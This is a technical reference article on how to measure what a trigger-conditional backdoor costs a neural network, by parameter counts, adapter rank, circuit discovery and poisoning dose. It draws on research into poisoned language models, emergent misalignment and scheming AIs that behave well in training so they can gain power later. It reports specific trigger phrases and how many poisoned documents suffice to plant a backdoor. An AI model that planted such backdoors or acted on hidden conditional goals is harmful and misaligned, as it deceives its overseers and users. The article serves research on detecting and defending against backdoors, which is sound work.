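# Measuring what a trigger-conditional behaviour costs a neural network

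## What a conditional policy is and what its cost could mean

A neural network's policy is the rule by which it maps inputs to outputs. Under a conditional policy, the network behaves one way on ordinary inputs and another way on inputs that contain a particular feature, called the trigger. Security researchers plant such policies to study them, attackers could plant them by tampering with training data, and ordinary training sometimes produces them unintentionally. How readily that happens should depend on the cost of the condition, which is how much more it takes for the network to behave differently when the trigger appears than to behave the same way throughout.

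Researchers have not agreed on a unit for this cost. They have counted parameters, training examples, and the bits needed to write a policy down. They have also measured the extra loss on ordinary inputs (loss is the error score that training reduces), the loss a network reaches when its weights have a given overall size, and how easily later training removes the behaviour. Statistical learning theory adds the local learning coefficient, which describes how fast the volume of nearby, almost equally good weights shrinks as the allowed increase in loss gets smaller. These measures often give conflicting results for the same network, partly because people have meant different things by "cost".

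### A language model with a trigger

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models trained to respond to a harmless trigger. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the developers scattered 25,600 altered documents through the training text, each in English up to a sequence of three Latin words and in French after it. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the words as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat". The 8-billion-parameter model continues an English prompt in English, but switches to French about 99% of the time when these words are added to the end.

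The Latin words are the trigger, and the switch to French is the payload, the behaviour that the trigger turns on. The gate is whatever part of the network's computation detects the trigger. This conditional policy is a backdoor because the developers put it there on purpose. The term also covers policies that someone installs by editing weights directly. Each altered document is a poisoned example, which pairs the trigger with the payload. Clean data are inputs without the trigger, paired with ordinary answers.

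*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French switch through the 32 layers of this model. In layers 3 to 7, attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text, gather information about the Latin words into the last position of the prompt. The signal then crosses the middle layers in a form that a detector of ordinary French does not pick up. The last layer converts it into a preference for French words, and one block in that layer accounts for about 62% of the effect. Gaperon could write French before anyone added a trigger, so the backdoor mostly had to connect the trigger to that existing ability.

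Finding the gate is harder than this sequence suggests. Antoun and colleagues split the model's internal activity into many separate directions, most of them inactive on any given input, and looked for directions that respond to the trigger. Some identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but switching them off rarely stopped the model from producing French. Removing a selected group of other directions, from the running total that every layer adds to, cut the rate of French by up to 79 percentage points. If we estimate how much of the network the gate uses by counting the components that respond to the trigger, we will therefore include some that don't control the output.

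Three rates describe how well a backdoor works. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, define them for a similar backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the model switches. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered prompts on which it does not switch. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, uses clean accuracy slightly differently, to mean the share of untriggered questions answered correctly. Khilar trained small models to name capital cities, but to agree with the user's wrong guess whenever the prompt began "Quartz ledger:". Their clean accuracy, about 0.88, therefore reflects the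 models' competence as well as any leakage of the payload.

Near-trigger accuracy gets the least attention of the three but matters a good deal for cost. When Kulumba and colleagues shuffled the three Latin words, four of the five wrong orders still produced French about 96% of the time, and complete reversal did so 70% of the time. Microsoft researchers reported in February 2026 that fragments of a trigger often suffice, and that in some models a single token (a word or piece of a word) is enough. The rule in the poisoned data was "these words in this order", but the network learned something closer to "these words", which is a simpler condition and presumably has a lower cost. Without near-trigger accuracy, readers can't tell which condition a published cost figure applies to.

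*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal definition. Given an original function f, a backdoored function f\*, a distribution D over inputs and a trigger x\*, the backdoor is valid at tolerance ε if f and f\* differ with probability at most ε on inputs from D, but f\*(x\*) ≠ f(x\*). The definition doesn't depend on how f\* came about, so it also covers conditional policies that nobody planted. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports several of these. In one experiment, GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes containing a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when asked what to do about boredom on a fishing trip, but none when asked the same about a road trip. The dataset contained no instruction to behave badly in sea-related contexts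 generally, so the model learned this condition from the recipes, and its harmful behaviour extended beyond what they had shown.

The cost of such a gate matters beyond computer security because of scheming, which *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines as performing well in training in order to gain power later. A schemer has a conditional policy triggered by signs that it has left training, and some arguments for expecting schemers rely on such a policy being simple. The Alignment Research Center's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* compares the well-behaved model to the original function and the schemer to the backdoored one. It also notes two differences that weaken the analogy. No adversary plants the scheming policy, and its trigger depends on the model's own reasoning about its situation, whereas a backdoor's trigger is usually a fixed phrase. Measurements on backdoors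 are the best available evidence of what a condition costs, but they come mostly from easy conditions.

### Three senses of cost

Cost can mean how much information, or how much of the network, is needed to specify the policy among those the network could have. This depends on the finished policy and the format of the network, not on how training reached it. Parameter counts, weight norms, description lengths and the local learning coefficient are all attempts to measure it.

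Cost can also mean what it takes to learn the policy, which is most naturally measured in training data. Souly and colleagues, for example, counted how many poisoned documents a model had to be trained on before its backdoor worked. Gaperon's developers chose to use 25,600 documents and did not look for the smallest number that would work, so their figure does not measure this cost.

The cost could also mean what it takes to keep the policy while training continues on data that never show the trigger. Souly and colleagues installed their language switch in three ways, each with a success rate of nearly 100%, and then trained on clean text alone for at least 1,700 further steps. The success rates fell slowly and at different speeds. One backdoor's success rate fell faster than another's early on but was higher after 3,000 steps, so even persistence may not reduce to a single number. Dubiński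 and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could then pass the standard tests for misbehaviour and still misbehave when the prompt asked for an answer formatted like code. The rise in loss on clean data also affects persistence, because if a policy raises that loss, further training can lower it by weakening the policy.

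*Backdoor Learning Curves* (2021) is an early example of how easily an argument can move from one sense of cost to another. It found that a model has to make its decision function significantly more complex to learn a backdoor, and that a model without the flexibility to do so can stay accurate on clean inputs while failing to learn the backdoor. This uses a claim about specification to explain a fact about learning. The explanation is convincing where complexity is scarce, but the 2021 result does not settle whether complexity is scarce in a network with billions of parameters, for a condition as small as three Latin words.

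### Two baselines

The cost of a conditional policy has to be measured against another policy. This baseline could be either the benign policy, which gives ordinary answers whether or not the trigger is present, or the always-on policy, which shows the payload on every input.

Most published figures use the benign policy as the baseline, which has to share everything with the conditional model except the poison, or the difference may not even have the right sign. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) examined a benchmark that scores methods for removing backdoors from image classifiers, partly by how much clean accuracy each method sacrifices. On models poisoned by an attack named WaNet, some methods seemed to raise accuracy. Xu and colleagues applied the same methods to a twin of each model, trained with the same recipe, schedule and random seed but with at most ten poisoned images and an attack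 success rate under 5%. The twins gained as well, by 1.84 percentage points on average across three methods. The gains came from a setting that stopped the learning rate from ever coming down, which left every model under-trained, so any further training could improve it. After Xu and colleagues changed that setting, the same methods lowered the twins' accuracy by 0.78 points.

Comparing the conditional model with even a perfect twin measures the combined cost of the gate and the payload, because the twin has neither. A large cost could mean that the trigger is hard to detect, or that the payload is something the network had never done before. Only a comparison with the always-on policy, which has the payload but no gate, can isolate the cost of the condition. If the always-on network has dropped its ordinary behaviour altogether, the difference also includes the cost of keeping that behaviour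 in the conditional network. The difference measures the condition alone when both policies are changes to the same starting model, or when the ordinary behaviour costs nothing.

An experiment on medical advice meets the proviso. The forum post *narrow misalignment is hard emergent misalignment is easy* and the later conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* concern language models fine-tuned on narrowly harmful data. In the post, the data were 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. A model can fit such data with a policy of giving bad advice only in medicine or a policy of behaving badly everywhere. Plain fine-tuning led to bad behaviour everywhere. To get the medicine-only policy reliably, the researchers had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers in other domains. Both versions start from the same chat model and give bad medical advice, so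 they differ by something close to a pure gate, described in the discussion below the post as an "if medical" filter.

### The 64-bit example

A network with one hidden unit is small enough that every measure can be worked out by hand. The example here is original to this reference.

Inputs are strings of 64 bits, and the trigger is present when the bits at eight given positions all equal 1. The correct output is 0 on clean inputs and √2 on triggered ones, and the training labels add Gaussian noise with a variance of 1. If a network predicts m when the true mean is μ, its expected log-loss is (μ − m)²/2 nats above the best achievable. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. The value √2 was chosen so that predicting 0 on a triggered input adds (√2)²/2 = 1 nat of expected log-loss.

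The network has a single ReLU unit, one that passes on whatever it receives if that is positive and gives 0 otherwise:

f(x) = a · max(0, w·x + b)

The unit has 64 input weights w, a bias b and an output weight a, for a total of 66 parameters. One solution sets the eight weights on the trigger positions to 1 and the other 56 to 0, with b = −7.5 and a = 2√2. On a triggered input the weighted sum is 8, the unit receives 8 − 7.5 = 0.5, and the output is 2√2 × 0.5 = √2, as required. If only seven of the eight bits match, the unit receives 7 − 7.5 = −0.5 and the output is 0. With fewer matches, the unit receives a lower value and the output is still 0. The input weights and the bias make up the gate, and the output weight sets the size of the payload.

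The 56 remaining weights have to be 0, since otherwise the output on triggered inputs would vary with bits that should not affect it. The bias can be anything above −8 and up to −7, provided the output weight changes to match. A bias of −7.5 puts the threshold halfway between seven matches and eight.

Clean inputs are drawn uniformly from all 64-bit strings that do not contain the trigger pattern. Without this exclusion, one string in 256 would contain the trigger by chance. Of the clean strings, 8 in 255, or about 3%, match seven of the trigger's eight bits. These near-triggers are common enough that the loss on clean data alone will penalize a gate that fires on them.

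The same network can also carry both baselines:

| Policy | Weights | Excess loss per clean example | Excess loss per triggered example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | all 0 | 0 | 1 nat |
| Always-on | input weights 0, b = 1, a = √2 | 1 nat | 0 |
| Conditional | eight input weights of 1, b = −7.5, a = 2√2 | 0 | 0 |

If a fraction p of the training examples contain the trigger, the benign policy has an average loss of p nats per example, the always-on policy has a loss of 1 − p, and the conditional policy has a loss of zero. At p = 0 the benign and conditional policies tie. This is the case in arguments about scheming, where the trigger never appears in training. At p = 1 the always-on and conditional policies tie, as in the medical-advice experiment. The loss by itself favours the conditional policy over both others only when p is between 0 and 1.

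### Four tests for a measure

A measure can depend on how the network is written down as well as on the function it computes. Doubling the eight input weights and the bias in the solution above and halving the output weight doesn't change the function, but it raises the sum of the squared parameters from 72.25 to 259. The number of non-zero parameters stays the same under that change, but it depends on the format of the inputs. If an earlier layer had already computed "all eight bits are 1", one input weight would be enough. Carlsmith raises a similar difficulty about measuring simplicity by the length of a program, which depends on the programming language. A measure that depends on such choices can still be useful, but only for comparing networks in the same format.

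The cost depends on the data distribution. If the first trigger bit were never 1 in clean inputs, a unit with a single input weight of 1 on that bit, a bias of 0 and an output weight of √2 would fit all the data perfectly, and the other seven trigger bits would add nothing to the cost. The formal definition from Christiano and colleagues includes this dependence, because its tolerance ε is a probability under D. The benign and conditional networks differ on 1 in 256 of all 64-bit strings but on none of the clean ones. Some dependence is reasonable, since a condition is easier to detect when nothing else resembles it, but a cost measured on one body of text may not carry over to another.

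The measured cost of a conditional policy always depends on the baseline, so the important question is whether the conclusion still holds when the baseline changes from the benign policy to the always-on one. A conditional policy may have a high cost relative to the benign policy mainly because of its payload, with the gate adding almost nothing. One might expect this of a network that has to learn a new language in order to switch to it. Gaperon had already learned French, so the gate should account for most of its cost.

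The hardest of the four tests is whether the measure predicts which policy training will select, and arguments about scheming rely on it. It can be settled only by cases where two policies fit the training data equally well, because the loss then can't explain why training selects one over the other. The medical-advice experiment comes close to such a case. Its data did not rule out a medicine-only policy, yet plain fine-tuning still produced the always-on one. A measure that assigned zero cost to the "if medical" gate would have given no reason to expect that result. When all the training data is clean, the choice is between the benign policy and the conditional one. Nobody has a comparable experiment on that choice with a trigger as subtle as a model's own judgement that training is over.

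## Counting parameters

Counting parameters, the individual numbers that training adjusts, is the most direct way to measure how much of a network a conditional policy needs. Published counts for similar backdoors range from six parameters to hundreds of millions. The networks differ in size, but much of that range comes from researchers counting different things.

### Five counts on one small network

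*Parameters changed* is the number of weights that differ between a starting network and the same network with the backdoor. *Non-zero parameters* is the number of weights in the finished network that are not zero, regardless of the starting network. *Adapter rank* applies when the backdoor is added through a LoRA adapter, a small trainable update to frozen weights. The update to each weight matrix is the product of two thin matrices, and the rank limits how many independent directions the update can act in.

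The other two counts come from switching off parts of the network. A *removal count* is the smallest number of components that must be set to zero to stop the payload. A *sufficient count* is the smallest number of components that can still produce the behaviour when everything else is set to zero.

The network in the 64-bit example has 66 parameters, and ten of them are nonzero in its conditional solution: eight input weights, the bias and the output weight. No solution has fewer nonzero parameters. Flipping any of the eight trigger bits changes the correct output, so each bit needs a nonzero weight. Without a bias, the unit could output 0 on inputs with a single trigger bit only if all eight weights were zero or negative, and then it could not respond to the full trigger.

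Setting a single parameter to zero can remove the behaviour. Setting the output weight to zero stops the payload, and so does setting any one of the eight input weights to zero, because the other seven add up to only 7, below the threshold of 7.5. Removing the bias instead makes the output grow with every matching bit, and raises the average excess loss on clean inputs from 0 to about 71 nats.

The number of parameters that suffice depends on the test. If the remaining parameters must also give the right output on clean inputs, all ten are needed. If a researcher tests only triggered inputs and counts any output of at least √2 as the payload, one input weight and the output weight are enough. These two parameters produce 2√2 on every triggered input, but also on about half of the clean ones, so most of the gate is missing.

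The number of parameters changed depends on the starting network. It is ten from the all-zero benign network and nine from the always-on network, because a bias of −7 allows the output weight to stay at √2. Another version of the benign network already has the eight input weights and the bias in place, but its output weight is zero. It computes the same function as the all-zero network, yet a single change gives it the backdoor. The count therefore measures the distance between two sets of weights, which can vary even when the two policies are the same.

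| Count | Value in the 64-bit example |
|---|---|
| All parameters | 66 |
| Non-zero parameters | 10 |
| Changed from the all-zero benign network | 10 |
| Changed from the always-on network | 9 |
| Changed from a benign network that already has the gate | 1 |
| Rank of the change to the input weights | 1 |
| Smallest removal that stops the payload | 1 |
| Smallest sufficient set, tested on all inputs | 10 |
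| Smallest sufficient set, tested on triggered inputs only | 2 |

The rank would be 1 even if the trigger involved all 64 bits, because the input weights of a single unit form a single row.

### Parameters changed

In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) compared backdoors that five language models wrote into the weights of classifiers with backdoors learned from poisoned training data. One classifier had about 235,000 parameters and read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. The trigger was a white patch of nine pixels in a corner of the image, and the payload was the answer "0".

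All five edited networks had an attack success rate of 100% and kept the original clean accuracy of 94.99%. The edits changed 6, 913, 1,052, 1,179 and 8,475 parameters. Training on poisoned images changed 214,748 parameters and gave an attack success rate of 99.82% and a clean accuracy of 95.19%. The counts differed by a factor of almost 36,000 for practically the same behaviour. Ordinary training adjusts nearly every weight a little and does not minimise the number changed, so the largest count mostly reflects how training works. The smallest count excludes any unchanged weights that the backdoor relies on, and Wang and colleagues caution that six changes might not be enough for another trigger or starting network.

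In their results on the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, the number of parameters changed to add a backdoor varied with the starting weights. The same editor added the same backdoor to three sets of starting weights, with 100% success each time. It changed 119,300 parameters in one case, 352,228 in another and 564,740 in the third, out of about 494 million.

Nor does a smaller edit necessarily do less damage. On ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 11 million parameters, four of the five editors produced a working backdoor, and the one that changed the fewest parameters harmed the network most:

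| ResNet-18 | Parameters changed | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean images wrongly given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the backdoor | – | 1.29% | 91.96% | 1.11% |
| Sparsest successful edit | 29,769 | 100% | 69.47% | 24.41% |
| Least damaging edit | 83,407 | 100% | 90.53% | 1.76% |
| Training on poisoned images | 11,183,562 | 94.58% | 90.67% | 1.82% |

After the sparsest edit, the network labelled almost a quarter of ordinary images of other things as "airplane", the target label, so it is partway to the always-on policy. Its low count comes with a much leakier gate, and comparing that count with the 83,407 as if both were for the same behaviour would be misleading.

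In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021) put a backdoor in a subnetwork that took up less than 0.05% of the capacity of VGG-16, an image classifier. Across ten trained copies, the median attack success rate was 100% and the median loss of clean accuracy was 0.24 percentage points. The same method reduced clean accuracy by 9.37 points on the much more compact MobileNet-V2. The subnetwork was narrow in both cases, but MobileNet-V2 had less spare capacity, which a parameter count alone doesn't measure.

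### Adapter rank

The same backdoor can look small when measured by rank and large when measured by the number of parameters changed, because a low-rank update can change every entry of a matrix while acting in only a few directions. When Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model on poisoned data through a low-rank (LoRA) adapter, 96.66% of all weights changed.

Two studies have varied the rank. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to recognise prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text to hijack a model. The trigger, a citation of a technical standard ("per RFC 8472 section 3.2"), made the model label an injection as benign. With 25 poisoned examples, rank-8 adapters averaged a 52.8% attack success rate, while rank-16 and rank-32 adapters reached 100%. Clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%,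 so rank 8 was enough for the ordinary task but not for a reliable backdoor.

Rank 8 might have been enough for the complete backdoor with more poisoned examples or longer training, since Lelle tested that rank with only one number of examples and one length of training. The rank-8 adapter also covered seven matrices in each of the model's 28 layers, so it had 8 × 196 = 1,568 directions in total. The trigger also affects the result. With a longer trigger made of common words, adapters of rank 16 averaged only 79.4% after the same number of poisoned examples.

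Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, tested adapters with ranks from 4 to 512 on BERT-large, an older language model. Higher ranks made the model more susceptible to backdoors and hardly affected its performance on clean data. Low-rank adapters also resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on some tasks. They explain this with a theoretical model in which a low-rank adapter leaves training fewer directions for separating triggered inputs from clean ones. Their experiments also varied the learning rate, which was ten times lower for high ranks and full fine-tuning than for low ranks. This difference probably doesn't account for the result, because a lower rate would normally slow the learning of a backdoor.

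The lowest ranks on record come from an earlier, different kind of experiment, in which Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, replaced whole feed-forward blocks of a trained model with low-rank matrices. In a toy model of 338,000 parameters, where a trigger word switched the output from positive words to negative ones, a rank-1 matrix reproduced the switch at its original strength. When the vocabulary also included neutral words, they used rank 2. In a model of 355 million parameters, fixing the output of two blocks at its average reduced the backdoor's success rate from 0.29 to 0.12, and rank-2 replacements raised it only to 0.19. Even the toy result doesn't show that the entire backdoor had rank 1, because the replacement left the rest of the poisoned network unchanged, including its internal representation of the trigger word,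 which the experiments suggested was part of the mechanism.

### Removing a backdoor and reproducing it

Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, looked for components that pass both a removal test and a sufficiency test. They fine-tuned Gemma-2-2b (about two billion parameters) and two Qwen models on 10,000 instructions with ordinary answers. They added 500 poisoned copies, each with a trigger tag before the instruction and a hateful sentence repeated ten times as the answer.

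All of this training updated adapter weights. In an ordinary, or dense, LoRA adapter, the input to a weight matrix passes through a narrow layer of r numbers called latents, all of which can contribute at every token. TopKLoRA, a sparse version, sets negative latents to zero and then keeps only the k largest at each token. The main Gemma experiments used r = 64 and k = 8. Each latent resembles a small gate and payload, since one set of weights determines when it is active and another determines what it adds to the model's computation.

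To find the latents behind the backdoor, Masiak and colleagues ranked them by how much they seemed to contribute to the difference between triggered and clean prompts. They then tested the top of the ranking in increasingly large portions, at sizes fixed in advance, on 1,000 triggered prompts. To pass the test of necessity, a portion had to stop the payload on every prompt when set to zero. To pass the test of sufficiency, it had to keep the attack success rate within two standard errors of the original when all other latents were set to zero. The smallest portion to pass both is the "verified circuit". The table gives medians over five training runs:

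| Gemma-2-2b adapter | Latents in total | Dense circuit | Sparse circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 448 | 400 (89.3%) | 100 (22.3%) |
| Nine layers | 4,032 | 2,800 (69.4%) | 300 (7.4%) |
| All 26 layers | 11,648 | 4,800 (41.2%) | 400 (3.4%) |

The sparse circuit was smaller in all 30 matched pairs of adapters, including 15 on the smaller Qwen model. When an adapter is spread over more layers, the sparse circuit's share of the adapter falls from 22.3% to 3.4%, but its number of latents rises from 100 to 400. Whether the backdoor becomes larger or smaller therefore depends on which measure is used.

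The dense figures are also less specific to the backdoor. As a control, Masiak and colleagues zeroed random sets of latents of the same size. This usually left the backdoor working in five of the six sparse groups of adapters, but usually destroyed it in five of the six dense groups, where it meant removing most of the adapter, which will break nearly anything the adapter does.

Stopping the payload took far fewer latents than the full circuit contained. Setting the top 1.2% to 6.8% of latents to zero was enough in the sparse adapters, compared with 20.6% to 38.9% in the dense ones. Similarly, in the 64-bit example, removing one parameter stops the behaviour but producing it takes ten, because a behaviour that needs several parts to work together stops when any of them fails. Redundancy increases the number of removals needed. If the example had a second, identical unit, and any output of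 at least √2 counted as the payload, stopping it would take two removals, though one unit would still be enough to produce it. The removal count is a poor measure of how many parameters the policy needs, and it matters most to defenders who prune networks.

Both tests used only triggered prompts, so a verified circuit could lack part of the gate, as the two-parameter set in the 64-bit example does. Masiak and colleagues checked that the intact models almost never produced the payload without the trigger, but this check covered the whole adapter, not the circuit alone.

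A circuit can also include latents that serve other functions. To check for this, the researchers trained clean twins of the Gemma models, using the same recipe and random seeds but no poisoned examples, and had another language model score the answers from 1 to 5. Before removal, the poisoned models followed instructions as well as their twins. In the nine-layer adapters, the twins scored 3.14, and the poisoned models scored 3.15 before the circuit was removed and 3.06 after. In the single-layer adapters, the twins scored 2.76, and removing the circuit lowered the poisoned models' score from 2.78 to 1.66. The backdoor and ordinary instruction-following evidently shared many latents in the single-layer circuit, so the single-layer count covers more than the backdoor.

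### Why any count is an upper bound

A circuit that passes these tests gives only an upper bound on the minimum size, because the search may have missed a smaller one. In the TopKLoRA experiments, one search method discards latents one at a time, starting with those that seem least important. When Masiak and colleagues had it go through the latents in random order instead, the median sparse circuit in the single-layer Gemma adapters grew from 22.3% of the adapter to 61.4%. The larger circuits also passed both tests, so anyone who had run only the random search would have reported a figure almost three times as high, with no sign of the error in the test results.

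The method also kept different latents when the search order changed. The resulting sets shared only 7% to 23% of their combined latents, with a common core of three to nine latents. Sufficient circuits are not unique in models of real nervous systems either. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which searches for circuits in networks built from maps of biological wiring, describes its circuit sizes as "best-found, not proven minimal".

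*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a small example of how a search for the smallest working set of components can stop too early. Six components each compute a bit from two input bits, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of the six computed bits are 1. The whole network reproduces the second input bit. One component does this alone, so the true minimum is 1. Another set has three components and fails if any one of them is removed, so a search that removes one component at a time would stop there, even though removing two at once would leave the one that works. A third set has two components, neither of which works alone, so even a search through all its subsets would stop at 2.

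Proving a minimum also requires a lower bound. Hadad and colleagues obtain one from "blocking sets", groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. The smallest collection that includes a member of each blocking set therefore can't be larger than the smallest working circuit. In the 64-bit example, each of the ten non-zero parameters is a blocking set by itself when the test covers all inputs, so the lower bound is ten, the same as the upper bound. Hadad and colleagues applied the method to small image classifiers, and in some runs the ordinary search had already found a circuit that matched the bound.

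The method assumes that adding components to a working circuit never breaks it. Masiak and colleagues found adapters where this is false. They trained twelve models in which the poisoned examples could update only certain latents, and one failed verification. Keeping only those latents reproduced the backdoor in just two of the other eleven, although a smaller circuit drawn from the same latents worked in all eleven. Some of the extra latents evidently suppressed the payload once the rest of the adapter was removed. For tests like these, a lower bound from blocking sets is not guaranteed to hold.

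In general, there is probably no efficient method that always finds the minimum. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of neurons for a given function is NP-hard, even with a single input. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would give efficient methods for a huge class of problems that are widely believed to have none. According to *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020), it is at least as hard to approximate the smallest sufficient set of neurons to within a certain logarithmic factor. Both results concern the worst case, and particular networks can be easy, as the 64-bit example is.

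The smallest circuit in one trained network can also be larger than the smallest that a network of the same design could use. In the models with restricted latents, where the poisoned examples could update only eight latents in each adapted matrix, the median circuit had 50 latents. In models trained without the restriction, it had 200. The design, training data and search method were the same, so the extra latents came from where training happened to put the backdoor.

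The choice of units matters just as much. Hadad and colleagues counted neurons in one of their classifiers and filters, which are whole groups of weights, in the others. Even with one kind of unit, the total can depend on how many are available. Masiak and colleagues gave nine-layer Gemma adapters 64, 128 or 256 latents per matrix, and the median circuit grew from 200 to 400 to 800 latents, although the behaviour had not become four times as complicated. The trend is rough, because they did only three runs at each width and one of the widest adapters had a circuit of about 200, but it suggests that training spreads a backdoor over however many latents are available.

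Dense adapters have a more basic problem, because their latents aren't a fixed unit. If A and B are the adapter's two matrices and M is any invertible matrix, replacing A with MA and B with BM⁻¹ leaves the product BA, and so the adapter's output, unchanged. But the latents are now mixtures of the old ones, so a circuit of 2,800 latents might become larger or smaller. TopKLoRA avoids most of this problem because it sets latents to zero according to their size, so mixing them would generally change the adapter's output.

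### Comparisons with the architecture and search held fixed

Researchers rarely need the true minimum number of parameters. They usually want to know which of two policies needs more, and for that it may be enough to use the same architecture, units and search method for both. If the search overshoots by a similar amount each time, the comparison will still be correct. Masiak and colleagues fixed the sizes to be tested in advance and used the same ones for dense and sparse adapters. Their result went the same way in all 30 pairs, which is hard to attribute to luck in the search.

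Using the same search for both kinds of adapter supports the ordering of their circuit sizes better than it supports the ratio. A random search order enlarged the sparse circuits but left the median dense circuit, which was already near the maximum, at 89.3% of the adapter. The dense circuit was four times the size of the sparse one under the usual order and only about one and a half times under the random order, so the same search overshot by different amounts on the two kinds of adapter. Changing the search method can even reverse an ordering. On one single-layer adapter, discarding latents one at a time gave a circuit of 20 latents, while taking the top of the ranking gave one of 150 or 200. On one of the nine-layer adapters, the same two methods gave circuits of 400 and 200. Small differences between counts are therefore unreliable even under matched conditions, unless several searches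 agree.

Masiak and colleagues trained clean twins but no always-on twins, so their circuit sizes include both the gate and the payload. In the 64-bit example, where the conditional policy can be compared with both baselines, the benign policy needs no non-zero parameters, the always-on policy needs two, and the conditional policy needs ten.

Even an exact parameter count might not predict which policy training selects. Small counts are informative because they are upper bounds, and a count of six shows that changing very few parameters can add a working condition to a trained network. But training does not minimize the number of weights it uses. It often penalizes their size, so loss at a given weight norm is a more natural guide to which policy it selects.

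## Poisoning dose: how many examples install the behaviour

The poisoning dose is the number of poisoned examples a network must be trained on before the payload reliably follows the trigger. It describes the training, whereas a parameter count describes the finished network. Published doses range from about 15 examples to well over 50,000 documents. The best-known result is that 250 documents are enough for models of very different sizes, which at first sight suggests that conditional policies require very little poisoned data.

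### Counts, fractions and thresholds

A dose can be a count, N, or a fraction, N/n, where n is the size of the training set. If success depends on the count, the 250 documents that poison a small model will also poison a large one that trains on 20 times as much text, but if it depends on the fraction, the large model needs 5,000.

The number of examples needed to install the behaviour depends on the success threshold. Lelle trained three adapters at each dose from 15 to 24 examples, using the "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" trigger. The average attack success rate was 31% at 15 examples, 73% at 20 and 94% at 24. The required dose is 20 examples for a 70% threshold and 23 for a 90% threshold. Single runs can be misleading in this range. At 22 examples, the average was 69%, lower than at 21, and the standard deviation across the three runs was 22 percentage points.

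Anyone measuring the dose also has to hold the trigger, the payload, the learning rate and the make-up of each training batch fixed, because changing any of these can change the dose several-fold.

### The 250-document result

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the number or the fraction of poisoned documents matters. They trained language models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each size trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using compute efficiently, and the two smaller sizes also trained on half and on twice that amount. For each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They trained each combination with three random seeds, making 72 models in total.

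Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a gibberish payload of 400 to 900 random tokens. An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to test prompts raised the perplexity of the model's continuations by more than 50. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log-loss per token, and it rises as text becomes less predictable.

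The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded in every set-up with 250, and perplexity then rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model. The same number of documents was therefore enough for both models, although the fraction was about 22 times smaller for the largest.

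Larger models also learn more from each example, which might have offset the dilution by clean text. The half-size and double-size training sets help to separate these two effects, because the amount of clean text differed fourfold between them at a fixed model size, and 250 documents still worked.

The three doses are too far apart to show that the threshold is exactly constant. It could lie anywhere between 100 and 250 poisoned documents, and a slow rise with model size could go unnoticed in that gap. Measurements taken during training are more informative, and they show that the backdoor began to work after a similar number of poisoned documents at every size. In the 500-document runs, the results for different sizes overlapped throughout.

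### Batches, steps and fine-tuning

The same pattern appeared with the switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues installed it by continuing to train a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, varying the share of poisoned text from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned samples, runs had similar attack success rates, whatever the share.

The arrangement of the samples did matter. When more of each batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned samples to reach the same success rate. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive gradient steps on poisoned data. A gradient step is one update of the weights, computed from the average over a batch, so a hundred similar examples in one batch produce only one update. In another experiment that fits this explanation, they trained the model on fully poisoned batches of 1,024 samples.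 The attack was strong after four batches, which is about 4,100 samples but only four steps. It took four batches whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or on 142,000.

The number of poisoned examples therefore approximates the number of training steps that include one only when those examples are sparse enough to fall mostly in different batches. This is normal in pretraining, but not necessarily in fine-tuning, where datasets are small.

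In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their fraction of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate at a given dose. They also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, and it passed 80% success at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In the formula they fitted to these runs, the required number of poisoned examples grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the training set size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the dose for 80% success by only about 17%. They caution that many other formulas would fit the same data.

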